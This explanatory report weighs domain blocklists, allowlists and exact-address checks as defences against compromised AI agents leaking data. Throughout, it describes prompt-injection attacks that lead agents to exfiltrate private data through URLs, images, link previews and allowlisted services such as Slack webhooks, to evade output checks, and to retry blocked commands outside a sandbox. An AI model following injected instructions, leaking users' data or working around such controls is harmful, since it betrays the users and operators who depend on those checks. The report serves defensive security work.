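# Do domain blocklists stop compromised AI agents from leaking data?

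## How a compromised agent leaks data, and where a network filter can act

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, takes actions on a computer as well as answering in text. It may read a user's email, search the web, edit files or run code. Much of this work needs a network connection, which can also carry information out. Network administrators have long used domain blocklists, which are lists of internet domains judged malicious, to keep people and machines away from phishing sites and malware. A filter refuses connections to the listed domains and permits all others. Agents raise a further problem, because an outsider can take over an agent's decisions while its software, passwords and network access all remain legitimate.

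### How an agent comes to follow an attacker

*Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design of an agent as a loop. The model writes a tool call, a structured request such as an order to fetch a page. The surrounding software executes the call and adds the result to the context window, the text the model works from. The model uses the result to choose the next call, and the loop continues until the model writes an answer for the user. The context window is the weak point because it holds the operator's rules, the user's request and the text of a stranger's web page in one sequence, and the model has only a limited ability to give the user's words more authority than the stranger's.

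Prompt injection exploits this weakness. An attacker hides instructions in content that an agent will read, and the agent obeys them. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, says he named it after SQL injection, an older attack on databases that also depends on mixing trusted and untrusted text. The user may never see the hostile content. For example, some agents automatically fetch a preview of any link in a conversation, and Lan and colleagues found that instructions could arrive in the title or description of the previewed page. An agent is compromised when it follows an attacker's instructions, whether they came through prompt injection or tampered software.

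No known defence prevents every injection. Vendors sell filters that they say catch 95% of attacks, which Willison considers a failing grade in web security because a malicious instruction can be phrased in so many ways. Microsoft (2025) combines several layers, including detection tools and the "deterministic" blocking of known methods of exfiltration, which means sending private data to someone not entitled to it. A deterministic block is a fixed rule whose outcome does not depend on how a model interprets a text. Microsoft also advises developers to expect that some attacks will succeed. Egress controls, the rules on what may leave a machine over the network, are meant to keep the data in when that happens.

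Willison argues that an agent can leak data only if it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside, a combination he calls the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of the three prevents the leak, but an assistant that cannot read its user's mail, or anything a stranger wrote, is of little use. The remaining option is to restrict communication with the outside. Willison lists more than a dozen products, from companies including Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic, in which researchers demonstrated such leaks between 2023 and 2025. He notes that the vendors usually fixed them by blocking the agent's way of sending data out. Users who connect tools from different vendors get no such fix, because no single vendor is responsible for the combination.

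### The path of one request

Suppose a user asks an agent for a museum's Sunday opening hours. The model writes a tool call containing the full web address, which consists of the domain (museum.example), the page for opening hours, and a field that selects Sunday. Nothing has left the machine yet, and the software that executes the call can read the whole address and anything the agent attaches to it. A check at this point has more information than any later one, but it may cover only some of the agent's ways of reaching the network. In Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, the list of domains that limits shell commands (text commands that run programs) does not limit the built-in tool for fetching web pages. Either each way of reaching the network needs its own check, or all of them need to pass through a common exit where traffic is checked.

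The machine must next turn the name museum.example into a numerical network address, which it does through the Domain Name System (DNS), using queries that pass from server to server. As Rose, Liu and Gibson (2026) point out in *Secure Domain Name System (DNS) Deployment Guide*, communication with the museum cannot begin until the lookup finishes, which makes the lookup an early and easy place to intervene. Protective DNS is a DNS service that refuses to resolve domains on a blocklist, generally by replying that the domain does not exist. Security organisations supply feeds of current threats that update the list automatically, and one service protects every laptop, server or sensor that sends its lookups there. The service can read only the queried name, not the page or the Sunday field, so it must treat all requests to a domain alike. The query is also an outbound message, which makes DNS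 itself a possible leak route.

Once the machine has the numerical address, it opens a connection, normally under TLS, the encryption used for "https" addresses. The opening message of a TLS connection has traditionally named the destination domain in plain text, so a firewall along the way can read it and compare it with a list. But *TLS Encrypted Client Hello*, a standard published by Rescorla, Oku and colleagues in March 2026, defines a way to encrypt the name. An observer can then tell which hosting provider the machine is contacting, but not which of the sites behind that provider. Organisations that manage their own machines can switch the feature off or intercept and decrypt the connections.

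An egress proxy is a server that all of an agent's outbound requests must pass through and that applies the filtering rules. To reach an encrypted site, the agent's machine sends the proxy a request to open a tunnel. In the classic form of that request, the proxy receives only the target's hostname and port, according to a draft from the IETF, an internet standards body. The proxy then either refuses the connection or permits it and relays encrypted data that it cannot read.

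The proxy can enforce its rules only if traffic cannot bypass it. Claude Code has an optional sandbox, a restricted environment in which shell commands have no direct route to the network, so a program that ignores the proxy cannot connect. Docker, whose software isolates programs from one another, similarly blocks an agent's raw connections and forces its traffic through a proxy. Both proxies allow or block connections based on the domain, and neither examines the contents of encrypted traffic by default.

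The machine sends the actual request, with the full address and any form data or file, only after the encrypted connection is open. HTTPS encrypts all of this, including the part of the address after the domain (Miessler, 2015, *Never Send Sensitive Information in the URL, Even Over HTTPS*). A filter between the machine and the site can therefore detect that the machine contacted museum.example, but not whether the request contained the user's tax return or a question about Sunday.

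A proxy has to decrypt the traffic to read that part. It answers in place of the museum's server, using a certificate that an administrator has set the agent's machine to trust. It then decrypts the request, applies its rules and encrypts the request again for the real server. Anthropic recommends a custom proxy of this sort to users who need stronger guarantees than a hostname check provides. Decryption also allows data loss prevention (DLP) software to inspect outgoing content for sensitive data, such as card numbers or passwords, and block or report it. DLP can also run on the agent's own machine before encryption, but it can't work elsewhere on the path because the content is encrypted there.

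At the far end the museum's server decrypts the request, returns the page and, very often, writes the requested address into a log.

A blocklist is a policy, as is its opposite, the allowlist, which permits connections only to approved domains, a rule engineers call default deny. An administrator can apply either policy through protective DNS, a firewall or a proxy, and that choice determines how much information is available for deciding what to block.

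| Point on the path | What a filter can read there | Controls that can act there |
|---|---|---|
| Tool call on the agent's machine | Full address and content | Rules in the agent's own software, DLP |
| DNS lookup | Queried name | Protective DNS |
| Opening of the connection | Destination domain, unless the client encrypts it | Firewall |
| Request for a tunnel through a proxy | Hostname and port | Egress proxy |
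| Encrypted web request | Full address and content, but only after decryption | Decrypting egress proxy, DLP |

### Why a web address is itself a message

A compromised agent can leak data just by loading a web page, because the server receives the address the agent requests. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) gives the made-up example `attacker.example/collect?data=<something private>`. If the agent loads that address, the attacker can read the private data in the server's log. The page can be empty, and the agent doesn't need to upload a file or fill in a form.

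A covert channel is a route that carries data although it wasn't meant to, and web addresses are among the easiest to overlook. An agent that is only allowed to browse can still send data in the addresses it requests. The request may also happen in the background, when software fetches an embedded image or prepares a link preview, so the user sees no sign of it. OpenAI's remedy depends on whether the exact address was already public, which is a stricter condition than whether the domain is reputable.

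Lan and colleagues ran an agent built on a small open model 480 times, each time asking it to summarise a web page that contained hidden instructions. The agent sent out private data in about 89% of runs, and safety checks on its final answer missed 95% of those leaks. The 89% figure does not predict how often a leading commercial agent would fail, because the researchers placed the secret directly in the model's context and gave it a minimal system prompt that covered little more than the format of tool calls. The missed leaks matter more for the design of defences. An agent can send out data in a request and then write an accurate, polite summary, so a defender has to examine outbound traffic as well as the final answer.

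### Requests that the agent does not make

The request that leaks data can also start on the device where someone reads the agent's output, rather than on the agent's machine. If the agent's reply includes an image stored on an outside server, the user's browser requests that image to display it, and the image's address can carry data like any other address. Willison (2026) describes a case in which an agent's messages could contain external images, so opening a message was enough to trigger the leak.

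Many chat applications fetch a preview of any link in a conversation. The security firm PromptArmor warns that these previews can let a link in an agent's message leak data without a click, whereas without previews the user would typically have to follow the link. It is up to whoever connects the agent to the chat service to prevent this. For example, software that posts to Slack can turn off previews for its own messages, a precaution that Willison (2024) relays from the security researcher Johann Rehberger.

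An egress proxy around the agent does not catch these requests, because they come from the user's browser or from the chat application. Browsers have a separate control, the content security policy (CSP), a list of the domains from which a web page may load images and other resources. web.dev's guide for web developers, *Content security policy*, explains that the site sends this allowlist and the browser enforces it. W3C's draft standard, *Content Security Policy Level 3* (2026), has separate rules for image sources and for connections that scripts open, and it describes the script connections as a tempting avenue for exfiltration. If a chat site permits images only from its own domain, the browser does not request images in a reply that come from other domains.

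Microsoft used this mechanism in May 2023 to stop its Bing Chat assistant from loading images in general, according to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post by the researcher who had reported the leak. A CSP applies only in the browser that displays the page, so it has no effect on a chat service that fetches previews from its own servers. Its rules for images and scripts also do not cover links that the user clicks. W3C recommends CSP as an extra layer behind other defences.

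### What a meaningful control has to do

Cutting an agent off from the network would stop these leaks but make the agent much less useful. Anthropic warns in its comparison of sandboxes that any setup that allows outbound traffic can still leak whatever the agent can read. The question is then how much protection a partial limit gives, and against whom.

The attacker who writes the hidden instructions also chooses where the data is sent, and can pick an address with the defender's filter in mind. A fair test has to assume this, so a control counts as meaningful here only if it still stops the leak. A filter that blocks only the destinations of earlier attacks may fail this test and still be useful against careless or automated crime.

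How well a blocklist works depends on its coverage, which is the share of malicious domains or addresses it contains at a given time. It also depends on detection delay, the time between a malicious site's launch, or its discovery by others, and its appearance on the list. Attackers can worsen both by replacing used domains with new ones, a practice called domain churn.

People disagree about how to stop these leaks. Some would block known-bad domains, on the premise that malicious domain names are "often known or knowable", as two US security agencies put it in 2021 guidance quoted by SecurityWeek. Others would allow only approved domains, so that nobody has to recognise an attacker's domain in advance. A third group thinks the domain is the wrong thing to check, and would examine the exact address or the content, or remove the channel.

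## The case for blocking known-bad domains

Attackers use domain names at almost every stage of an attack, so a network that refuses to look up malicious names can interrupt many kinds of attack with one control. This is the central argument of *Selecting a Protective DNS Service* (2021), joint guidance from the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The guidance gives four examples: a user mistypes an address and reaches a malicious site, a phishing email links to one, an infected device requests commands from a remote server, and an attacker copies data from the device to a remote host. In a separate notice, CISA (2021) wrote that blocking known-malicious domains can "greatly reduce the effectiveness" of ransomware, phishing, botnet and malware campaigns. Both texts predate today's AI agents, but an agent's machine looks up names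 the same way any other computer does.

### How a blocklist is made and enforced

A domain goes onto a blocklist when somebody has evidence against it. Users report suspicious sites, and researchers crawl the web for fake login pages. Analysts run captured malware on an isolated machine to see which domains it contacts, and they search registration records for lookalike names or batches of domains that one person bought together. Providers of protective DNS typically combine open-source, commercial and government feeds of these findings, according to NSA and CISA. Some also flag domains that nobody has reported. For example, some malware generates many domain names by formula so it can switch to another when defenders block one, and software can recognise some of these names because they look random.

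In Britain, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) runs a scheme called Share and Defend with the telecoms company BT. Computer Weekly reports that the scheme collects reports from the public, industry threat intelligence, data from protective DNS providers and takedown records. Internet service providers receive the combined data and use it to filter their customers' lookups.

Many operators store the list as a response policy zone, a database of rules for how a DNS server answers requests for listed domains. The server may reply that the domain doesn't exist, send the user to a warning page, or "sinkhole" the request by directing it to a harmless server. It usually also checks the domain's numerical address, which can catch a new domain on a known malicious server. NCSC's *Protective Domain Name Service (PDNS)* describes how the centre writes such rules for public bodies and reviews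 them to avoid accidentally blocking legitimate sites. With automatic updates, DNS can counter a threat across a whole network within minutes, according to Rose and colleagues.

Other programs apply lists themselves. A mail server, for instance, can check a published list to decide whether to accept a message. All major email providers, the major web browsers and some public DNS services use domain blocklists, according to *SAC127* (Aaron, 2026), a presentation for an advisory committee of ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the internet's domain names. Firewalls and web gateways can apply the same kind of list to connections that pass through them.

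### Blocklists in an AI product

Google checks the links in its Gemini assistant's answers using detection based on Safe Browsing, the service behind Chrome's dangerous-site warnings. If a user asks for a summary of an email thread that contains an unsafe link, the summary shows "suspicious link removed" instead. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) presents this as a defence against both harmful sites and exfiltration, since a compromised model may write a link that carries private data.

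Gemini treats images more strictly than links. It displays no images from outside servers, whatever the server's reputation, and Google says this protects it from EchoLeak, a vulnerability in which an image leaks data without a click. Most answers lose little without outside images, but removing every link would make an assistant much less useful, so Google uses reputation to decide which links to keep. Google does not report how many data-carrying links this check catches.

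*Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026), an update from Google's security team, again lists cleaning web addresses among Gemini's fixed-rule defences. A central policy engine holds the settings for these defences, so staff can respond to a new attack by changing a rule, which is faster than retraining a model. Any blocklist shares this advantage, provided someone has noticed the attack. Gavish does not name Safe Browsing, so it is unclear how much of the current check depends on it.

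### Hostile pages and outgoing data

A blocklist can keep an agent from reading a hostile page, and it can stop an already compromised agent from contacting the server where the attacker collects data. One refused lookup may do both, but defenders have much better evidence for identifying hostile pages than collection servers. Anyone who visits a fake login page or a malware download can see it, so a crawler can find it and a victim can report it. A server that only collects data can return an empty page, so investigators generally can't learn its purpose without the hidden instructions that named it or a record of what a compromised agent sent there.

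NSA and CISA describe the usual categories of blocked domains: phishing sites, sites that distribute or control malware, computer-generated domain names, and content such as gambling that an employer may not want on its network. They name exfiltration as a reason to filter DNS, but describe no separate category for servers that only receive stolen data. Such a server is most likely to be listed if the attacker also uses it for phishing or malware.

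Filtering the pages an agent reads also misses hidden instructions that can arrive in an email or in a comment on a popular website. In those cases there is no hostile domain to block when the agent reads the instructions, so a blocklist can stop the leak only if it includes the domain the data is being sent to.

### Official programmes

US federal civilian agencies must use CISA's protective DNS service for their outbound lookups (CISA, *Encrypted DNS Implementation Guidance*, 2024). The service opened in September 2022 and is free to them. When a lookup matches the threat data, the service blocks or redirects it and alerts both the agency and CISA (CISA, *Protective Domain Name System Resolver Service Frequently Asked Questions*, 2024). By July 2024, more than 104 agencies had joined, and the service was handling an average of 1.6 billion queries a day (CISA, *Protective Domain Name System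 Resolver Service Fact Sheet*, 2024). According to TechRadar's *The US government wants to offer better cybersecurity to major infrastructure firms*, CISA later extended the programme beyond federal agencies and called it "proven" and "cost-effective", and the service had blocked nearly 700 million connection attempts since 2022.

In March 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical guidance for federal agencies and industry, told organisations to use protective DNS "wherever technically feasible" (Rose et al., 2026). Two of the guide's three authors work for Infoblox, which sells protective DNS.

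State, local, tribal and territorial governments in the US can use Malicious Domain Blocking and Reporting (MDBR), a service from the non-profit Center for Internet Security. Members send their DNS requests to servers run by the internet company Akamai, which check each one against a list of known and suspected malicious domains. The center's *Malicious Domain Blocking and Reporting (MDBR)* states that this can block "the vast majority of ransomware infections" by preventing first contact with the domain that delivers the ransomware, but the provider's page offers no measurement to support the claim. Federal support for state and local cybersecurity programmes ended in 2025, and MDBR, which used to be free, has required a paid membership since June of that year, according to the center's *2025 Year in Review*.

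The NCSC has offered protective DNS to British public bodies free of charge. In October 2023 the trade association techUK (2023) reported that more than 1,200 organisations were using it. In 2022 the service handled 810 billion queries and blocked 11 billion, or about 1.4%. MDBR blocked 7.8 billion of 908 billion queries that year, or about 0.9%, according to the Center for Internet Security's *How to Strengthen Your Web Security Your Way*.

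Totals of this size show that blocklists work at national scale and that people's machines try to reach listed domains. They are weaker evidence of how many attacks the lists prevented. One infected machine can repeat the same lookup thousands of times, and a lookup of an unlisted malicious domain looks like ordinary traffic.

### ICANN's cautions

ICANN's Security and Stability Advisory Committee reviewed DNS blocking in its May 2025 report, *SAC127*. The committee takes no position on whether particular blocks are proper. It describes the technique as relatively easy to implement but effective only for users who rely on the DNS server that applies the block. Anyone who switches to another DNS server or uses a virtual private network can get around it.

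An operator has more control over an agent's machine than an internet provider has over its customers' machines, so it can close some of these gaps. NSA and CISA advise organisations to block DNS traffic to unapproved servers, including encrypted DNS. They also warn that protective DNS has no effect on software that connects directly to an IP address, because the software makes no DNS lookup. An agent that can run its own commands therefore needs a firewall or an egress proxy as well as filtered DNS.

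The committee's other concern is damage to legitimate services. Blocking a domain also blocks every name beneath it, and Aaron points out that other domains may depend on the blocked one. List operators therefore have good reason to hesitate before blocking a large shared service, even when one of its customers is malicious. Users may also mistake a block for an outage and try an insecure workaround. An agent trying to finish a task might do the same. The committee recommends that DNS servers return a standard code showing that they have blocked a name, which would let the agent's software stop and report the block.

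### Why the argument carries over to agents

The simplest form of protective DNS only requires pointing a network's lookups at the provider's server. An agent's operator can make this change in the sandbox, where it covers every program that uses the normal DNS settings. The operator doesn't need to know what the agent will be asked to do. This matters most for research agents, which follow search results to sites that their operators could not have listed in advance.

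Blocklists also seem to interrupt little legitimate work. *Is Protective DNS Blocking the Wild West?* (Plonka, Palacio and Perouli, 2025) compared three free threat lists with a week of real DNS traffic on a network that serves research and education institutions. Of 1.79 million distinct names in the traffic, about 3,140 matched at least one list. Even if every match had been a mistake, the three lists together would have blocked fewer than one name in 500.

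A single wrong entry can still cause trouble if many people need the site. Plonka and colleagues note that one curator kept blocking a frequently requested domain while another made sure it stayed available. They also found it hard to learn why a given domain was on a list. An operator whose agent fails on a blocked site may have no quick way to tell whether the site is a real threat or was listed by mistake.

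The best evidence for blocklists concerns criminals who keep using the same domains. Quad9, a public protective DNS service, refused more than 14 billion lookups of just 50 domains in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trends H1 2026*. In the previous six months it refused 3.7 billion lookups of a handful of domains belonging to Omnatour, a network that spreads malware through advertising, according to *Trends H2 2025*. The British service made 11 billion blocks across 420,000 domains in 2022, an average of about 26,000 per domain.

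Some attacks on agents could follow the same pattern. An attacker who plants the same hidden instructions on many web pages may direct every compromised agent to send its data to one domain. Once somebody reports that domain, the list can protect the agents that have not yet contacted it. The list would also stop tampered software from fetching further code from a known malware site.

DNS filtering also leaves a log. NSA and CISA recommend keeping old lookups so that investigators can search them for domains they learn about later. CISA stores its records for up to six months, then keeps them in cloud storage for another three years. If an operator learns in June that a domain was collecting stolen data, the log can show which agents looked it up in May. The data will already be gone, but the operator can replace the exposed passwords. A refused lookup is even more useful because it can alert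 the operator while the agent is running, so the operator can pause it and check what it has read. Without a blocklist, a DNS log would contain the same lookups but wouldn't mark the few that deserve attention.

A blocklist can prevent a leak only if it includes the attacker's domain before the agent contacts it. That is a reasonable expectation when a campaign hits thousands of victims through the same few servers. It is much less certain when an attacker registers a domain to target one company's agent. A shared blocklist helps the first victim least because nobody has reported the domain yet, and pattern detection has few clues if the name looks ordinary.

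## The case for allowing only approved domains

An allowlist blocks a domain that an attacker registered this morning because nobody has approved it. The defender doesn't need a report or threat feed to flag the domain, so it doesn't matter how long detection takes or how often attackers switch domains. The argument for default deny is that an operator who sets an agent to fix bugs in one codebase can usually list the services the work requires, while nobody can list every address that an attacker might register, rent or break into.

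Gaps in an allowlist are also easier to notice than gaps in a blocklist. If a blocklist lacks an entry, the data leaves and the agent carries on, so the operator may never learn of the gap. If an allowlist lacks an entry, a download fails and someone can add the domain. For example, when the firewall for Copilot cloud agent, which writes code on GitHub's servers, blocks a request, GitHub adds a warning to the pull request, the page where people review the proposed change. The warning shows the blocked address and the command that tried to reach it. However, legitimate work can stall until somebody responds.

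### Who recommends it

NVIDIA's AI Red Team attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses. The company's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* lists three controls that the team considers mandatory for agents that run code. Two stop an agent from writing files outside its working folder and from changing its own configuration. The third blocks network connections except to known-good destinations. Developers' machines often hold access keys and valuable source code, and unrestricted network access lets an attacker copy these out or take remote control of the machine.

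NVIDIA still recommends a blocklist, maintained by the company, that no user can override. For any unlisted destination, it recommends that the sandbox prompt the user. OpenAI (2026) describes a similar policy for its own staff's use of Codex, its coding agent. Codex can reach expected destinations freely, needs approval for unfamiliar ones, and is always blocked from some. The sample policy forbids pastebin.com, where anyone can post text. A list of malicious domains would probably omit it because the site is legitimate.

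Government agencies have moved in the same direction. On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026) announced joint guidance on AI agents with the NSA, Britain's NCSC and agencies from Australia, Canada and New Zealand. The agencies want a human to approve high-impact actions, and TechInformed reports that their examples include network egress, system resets and the deletion of critical records. This treats an outbound connection as blocked until a person approves it, though it is not quite a call for allowlists.

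Approval prompts bring back some of the difficulty that an allowlist avoids, because the user has to judge an unfamiliar domain in a few seconds with little evidence. NVIDIA warns that people who see many prompts start to approve them without reading, and it recommends narrow allowlists partly to reduce the number of prompts. It also advises against remembering approvals, since an attacker can later exploit a legitimate one. Claude Code is less strict. It keeps an approved host allowed for the rest of the session, and the user can save the approval for future sessions.

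### How a sandbox enforces the list

Suppose a coding agent runs a script that installs a package. The script starts a second program, which tries to send a file to an unapproved server. The allowlist stops the transfer only if several things work.

The agent must not be able to change the proxy or its rules. Claude Code runs its proxy outside the sandbox, and the sandbox prevents commands from writing to Claude Code's settings files. An administrator can also restrict the list to the organisation's entries, since developers can otherwise add their own domains.

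The program must also have no way around the proxy. Programs normally get a proxy's address from environment variables, which they can ignore. On Linux, Claude Code therefore runs each sandboxed command in a separate network space with no outside connection, and on macOS the operating system blocks every connection except the one to the proxy. In a container, a firewall can reject outbound traffic that does not come from the proxy. These restrictions break some ordinary tools. For example, most database drivers ignore proxy settings, so they cannot connect from inside Claude Code's sandbox even to an approved host.

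A check in the agent's own software can inspect the command that starts the script, but not the second program. NVIDIA therefore wants the operating system to enforce the rules. The operating system's limits cover every process in the sandbox, however it started, so the second program inherits the script's restrictions.

The proxy compares the hostname in each request it receives with the list. The same entry can match different hosts in different products. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that in Codex on a user's machine, `example.com` matches only that exact host, and `*.example.com` matches its subdomains but not `example.com` itself. In Copilot, `example.com` also matches its subdomains. GitHub also accepts entries with a path, so an operator can permit one project's folder on a package server and nothing else there. On an encrypted site, a proxy has to decrypt the traffic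 to enforce such a rule.

Wildcards need particular care on cloud domains. Any customer of Amazon's cloud can create storage under amazonaws.com, so a company that approves `*.amazonaws.com` to reach its own files also approves an attacker's storage. PromptArmor's *What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (2026) recommends entering the exact host instead.

An approved name can still lead to the wrong machine. Whoever controls a domain's DNS records can point the name at an address inside the agent operator's network, which is called DNS rebinding. After a name passes the list, Claude Code's proxy looks it up and refuses the connection if the name resolves only to local addresses. Local addresses include that of the cloud metadata service, which can give login credentials to programs on a cloud machine. Codex also refuses private network addresses by default, and it blocks the connection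 if the lookup fails. OpenAI calls Codex's check "best-effort" because the name could resolve to a different address by the time the connection opens. Full protection requires connecting to the same address that the proxy checked.

The proxy also relies on the hostname that the program gives it, and Anthropic warns that a program may be able to name an approved host and reach a different one. *Beyond permission prompts*, Anthropic's account of the sandbox's design, describes a successful prompt injection as "fully isolated". The evidence better supports the company's current documentation, which says that the sandbox reduces risk but is "not a complete isolation boundary".

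### What coding agents permit by default

Many users never change a default, so how widely these controls apply depends on the defaults the makers choose. The table summarises the defaults for shell commands in documentation current between June and November 2026.

| Agent | Network access by default | Ready-made list |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, user's machine | No network sandbox; once the user turns it on, new domains need approval | Empty |
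| Claude Code, cloud | Limited to a list | About 130 entries, including code hosts, package sources and cloud services |
| Codex, user's machine | Off | Empty |
| Codex, cloud | Open during setup, then off | Optional list of about 70 domains, including github.com and google.com |
| Copilot cloud agent | Limited to a list | Package sources, container registries, certificate authorities and browser downloads |

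On a user's own machine, Claude Code relies on permission prompts until the user turns on the sandbox. Even then, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox if it cannot start, for example because a component is missing. If the sandbox blocks a command, Claude may retry it outside the sandbox. Depending on the mode, the user or a separate AI model reviews that retry, and in the most permissive mode neither does. Administrators can switch off both fallbacks. An agent that looks for a way around a block is therefore a practical concern, since Claude Code itself may provide one.

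Codex has stricter defaults, but a user can loosen them by accident. If the user turns on network access for commands, those commands get unrestricted access unless the user also turns on a separate proxy feature. With that feature on, Codex blocks all outside destinations except those the user allows.

The cloud version avoids part of the problem by splitting the work into two stages. Setup scripts have full internet access so that they can install what the project needs. Codex deletes the environment's stored secrets before the agent starts, and the agent then works offline. This suits projects whose needs are known in advance. For other projects, OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes how to turn the network on, with an allowlist and an optional limit to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS requests, which normally fetch information rather than submit it. The limit stops simple uploads, but an agent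 can still leak data by putting it in the web address.

The ready-made lists are convenient because a coding agent that cannot download packages often cannot build or test anything, but they are also broad. Anthropic's list for cloud sessions includes `*.amazonaws.com` and `*.googleapis.com`, as well as gist.github.com, where people post snippets of text, and `*.datadoghq.com`, where companies send their software's logs. The case for default deny depends on the defender knowing what one task needs. A vendor's list has to cover what thousands of customers might need, so it includes many services that any one agent will never use.

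Operators can narrow these lists. A Claude Code user can clear one checkbox to remove the default entries and then write a new list. Anthropic also sends GitHub traffic from cloud sessions through a dedicated proxy. The proxy allows GitHub API requests only for repositories the user attached to the session, which is much stricter than approving all of github.com.

Copilot's list covers the usual sources of software, which GitHub says include the registries for JavaScript and Python packages. Since April 2026, administrators can set the firewall and the list for a whole organisation, although by default each repository still has its own settings, according to GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* (2026).

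Operators who read only the list of approved domains can easily overestimate what it controls. GitHub's firewall covers only the processes that the agent starts through its command-line tool, not setup steps or MCP servers, which are add-on programs that connect an agent to other tools and services. GitHub also acknowledges that sophisticated attacks may get past the firewall. Claude Code has a similar gap. MCP servers on the user's machine run outside the sandbox, and in the cloud their traffic goes through Anthropic's servers and bypasses the session's allowlist.

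### A separate list for each role

An operator with several agents can give each one a list that fits its job. Maiti (2026), in *Caging the Agents*, describes a security design for nine agents at a healthcare technology company, where a leak could expose patients' records. The design has three lists:

- Research and development agents may contact Anthropic's model service, GitHub and the project tracker Linear.
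- Operations agents may contact Anthropic's model service and two messaging services, Slack and Telegram.
- Security audit agents may contact Anthropic's model service, the company's own agent machines and Google Cloud's metadata service.

Suppose an operations agent reads a document with hidden instructions to send the results of a database query to an outside web address. Kubernetes, the software that manages the agents' containers, blocks the connection and logs the attempt because the address is not on the operations agent's list of approved domains. The block is deterministic, so the agent cannot get past it by persuasion. A research agent that read the same document could not send data through Slack or Telegram either, because its list leaves out services its job does not require.

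Even short lists need maintenance. Maiti notes that the rules need regular updates or software that follows DNS, because large services often change their IP addresses. Developers also need temporary exceptions when an agent starts a new task.

Maiti presents the design as deployed, but the paper's summary of the fleet's progress lists the per-agent allowlists as part of a planned move to Kubernetes. The newest machine image, from March 2026, filtered DNS and logged outbound connections. The allowlists are therefore useful as an example of a detailed design, but there is no record yet of them stopping an attack.

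The choice of services also limits what the lists could achieve, because Slack, Telegram, GitHub and Linear all accept free text and let outsiders open accounts. The operations list includes hooks.slack.com, which receives automated messages for Slack customers generally, so a hostname rule cannot distinguish the company's workspace from an attacker's. Maiti writes that an agent under these policies cannot reach arbitrary webhooks (addresses that accept automated messages), but this is too strong for an agent allowed to contact hooks.slack.com.

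PromptArmor suggests asking a few questions before approving a domain. Could an outsider obtain an address under it? Would the service accept a submission made with an outsider's access key, or deliver one to a place an outsider controls? If the answer to any of these is yes, the entry permits more than the operator intended. The allowlist still helps by confining the attacker to a few services instead of the whole internet, but data can still leak through those services.

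### Agents with no filter

Many agents lack even this much protection. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) compares four open-source agents modelled on OpenClaw, an assistant that runs on the user's own machine and can work with files, email and online accounts. The researchers sorted such agents into four design groups and chose the most popular project in each. OpenClaw and Nanobot, a deliberately small alternative, had no network filtering. IronClaw, which prioritises security, filtered some traffic. Only NemoClaw, NVIDIA's wrapper that runs OpenClaw inside a sandbox, had a full filter.

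The researchers then attacked each agent in a virtual machine, mostly with the recommended default settings, and recorded its activity from within the operating system. An attack counted as successful if it worked once in three attempts. Every agent except NemoClaw fetched an arbitrary web address, three of the four in all. IronClaw did so even though it has an allowlist for tools that run in its own sandbox, so a partial filter was not enough to prevent the attack.

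Four projects are too few to represent the whole market, and the researchers left out coding agents because the companies that make them control the environment more tightly. The result still affects many people. OpenClaw had more than 360,000 stars on GitHub by May 2026, making it one of the most popular projects on the site.

In a separate test, the researchers got all four agents, including NemoClaw with its filter, to message people the agents had no permission to contact. NemoClaw used Telegram in these tests, and a rule that allows Telegram's domain allows messages to anyone on Telegram. Pirch and colleagues suggest also restricting which accounts an agent may contact on a messaging service. A list of domains cannot enforce that restriction, because the recipient's name is inside the request.

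## The case for checking the exact address or removing the channel

A domain rule treats every request to a site alike, whether the agent is asking a museum for its opening hours or sending it the user's tax return. Some defenders would therefore check whether each request could contain private data, or remove the agent's means of sending it, rather than judge whether the site is trustworthy.

### OpenAI's objection to trusted-site lists

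OpenAI argued in January 2026 that allowing only well-known websites helps but leaves two problems. Many legitimate sites support redirects, which forward a visitor to another address. If a filter checks only the first domain, a link can start on a trusted site and end on the attacker's. People also visit far more sites than a short list can hold, so a strict list produces frequent false alarms, and users learn to click through the warnings.

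A check that runs only once, before the agent opens the link, can't block a redirect to another site. The redirect opens a new connection, though, so an egress proxy with an allowlist can refuse the second domain.

Some evidence supports the worry about warnings. In an August 2026 Anthropic study, testers replaced one permission prompt per session with a prompt for a clearly dangerous command. Willison reports that only 13.6% of the 1,053 paid developers refused it. The prompts concerned commands, not links, and Anthropic was arguing for an AI reviewer that would have blocked 89% of those actions. Even so, a control that ends by asking the user probably gives less protection than it appears to.

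### How the exact-address rule works

OpenAI's alternative starts from the idea that an address already public on the web, independently of anyone's conversation, is much less likely to contain a particular user's secrets. The check has four steps:

1. A crawler, the kind of program that search engines use to discover pages, explores the public web and records the addresses it finds. It has no access to users' conversations or accounts.
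2. When an agent is about to load an address automatically, software looks for that exact address in the crawler's record.
3. If the address is there, the agent loads the page or image without asking.
4. If it is missing, the software either tells the agent to try another website or shows the user a warning that the link may include information from the conversation. The user can still choose to open it.

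In the museum example, the crawler has probably recorded the opening-hours page, so the agent can load it. If hidden instructions make the agent add the user's home address to the end of the link, the crawler will have no record of the resulting URL, so the agent won't load it automatically, however reputable the museum is. Like an allowlist, the rule also works against a collection server that nobody has reported yet.

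Redirects also become less dangerous. A public address contains nothing about the user, so the operator of a site that receives the forwarded request learns little except that somebody opened the link.

The rule makes some ordinary browsing harder. A page published an hour ago may not be in the record yet, and an address that contains a new search query almost certainly isn't. An agent that searches a library's catalogue by building such an address would have to find another way or ask the user.

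### What OpenAI promises

OpenAI claims to guarantee only that the agent will not quietly leak user-specific data through the address itself when it fetches something. The word "quietly" matters because a user can approve the request. The guarantee covers only addresses, not the text of an email the agent sends or a file it uploads. OpenAI also does not promise that a page with a public address is truthful or free of hostile instructions.

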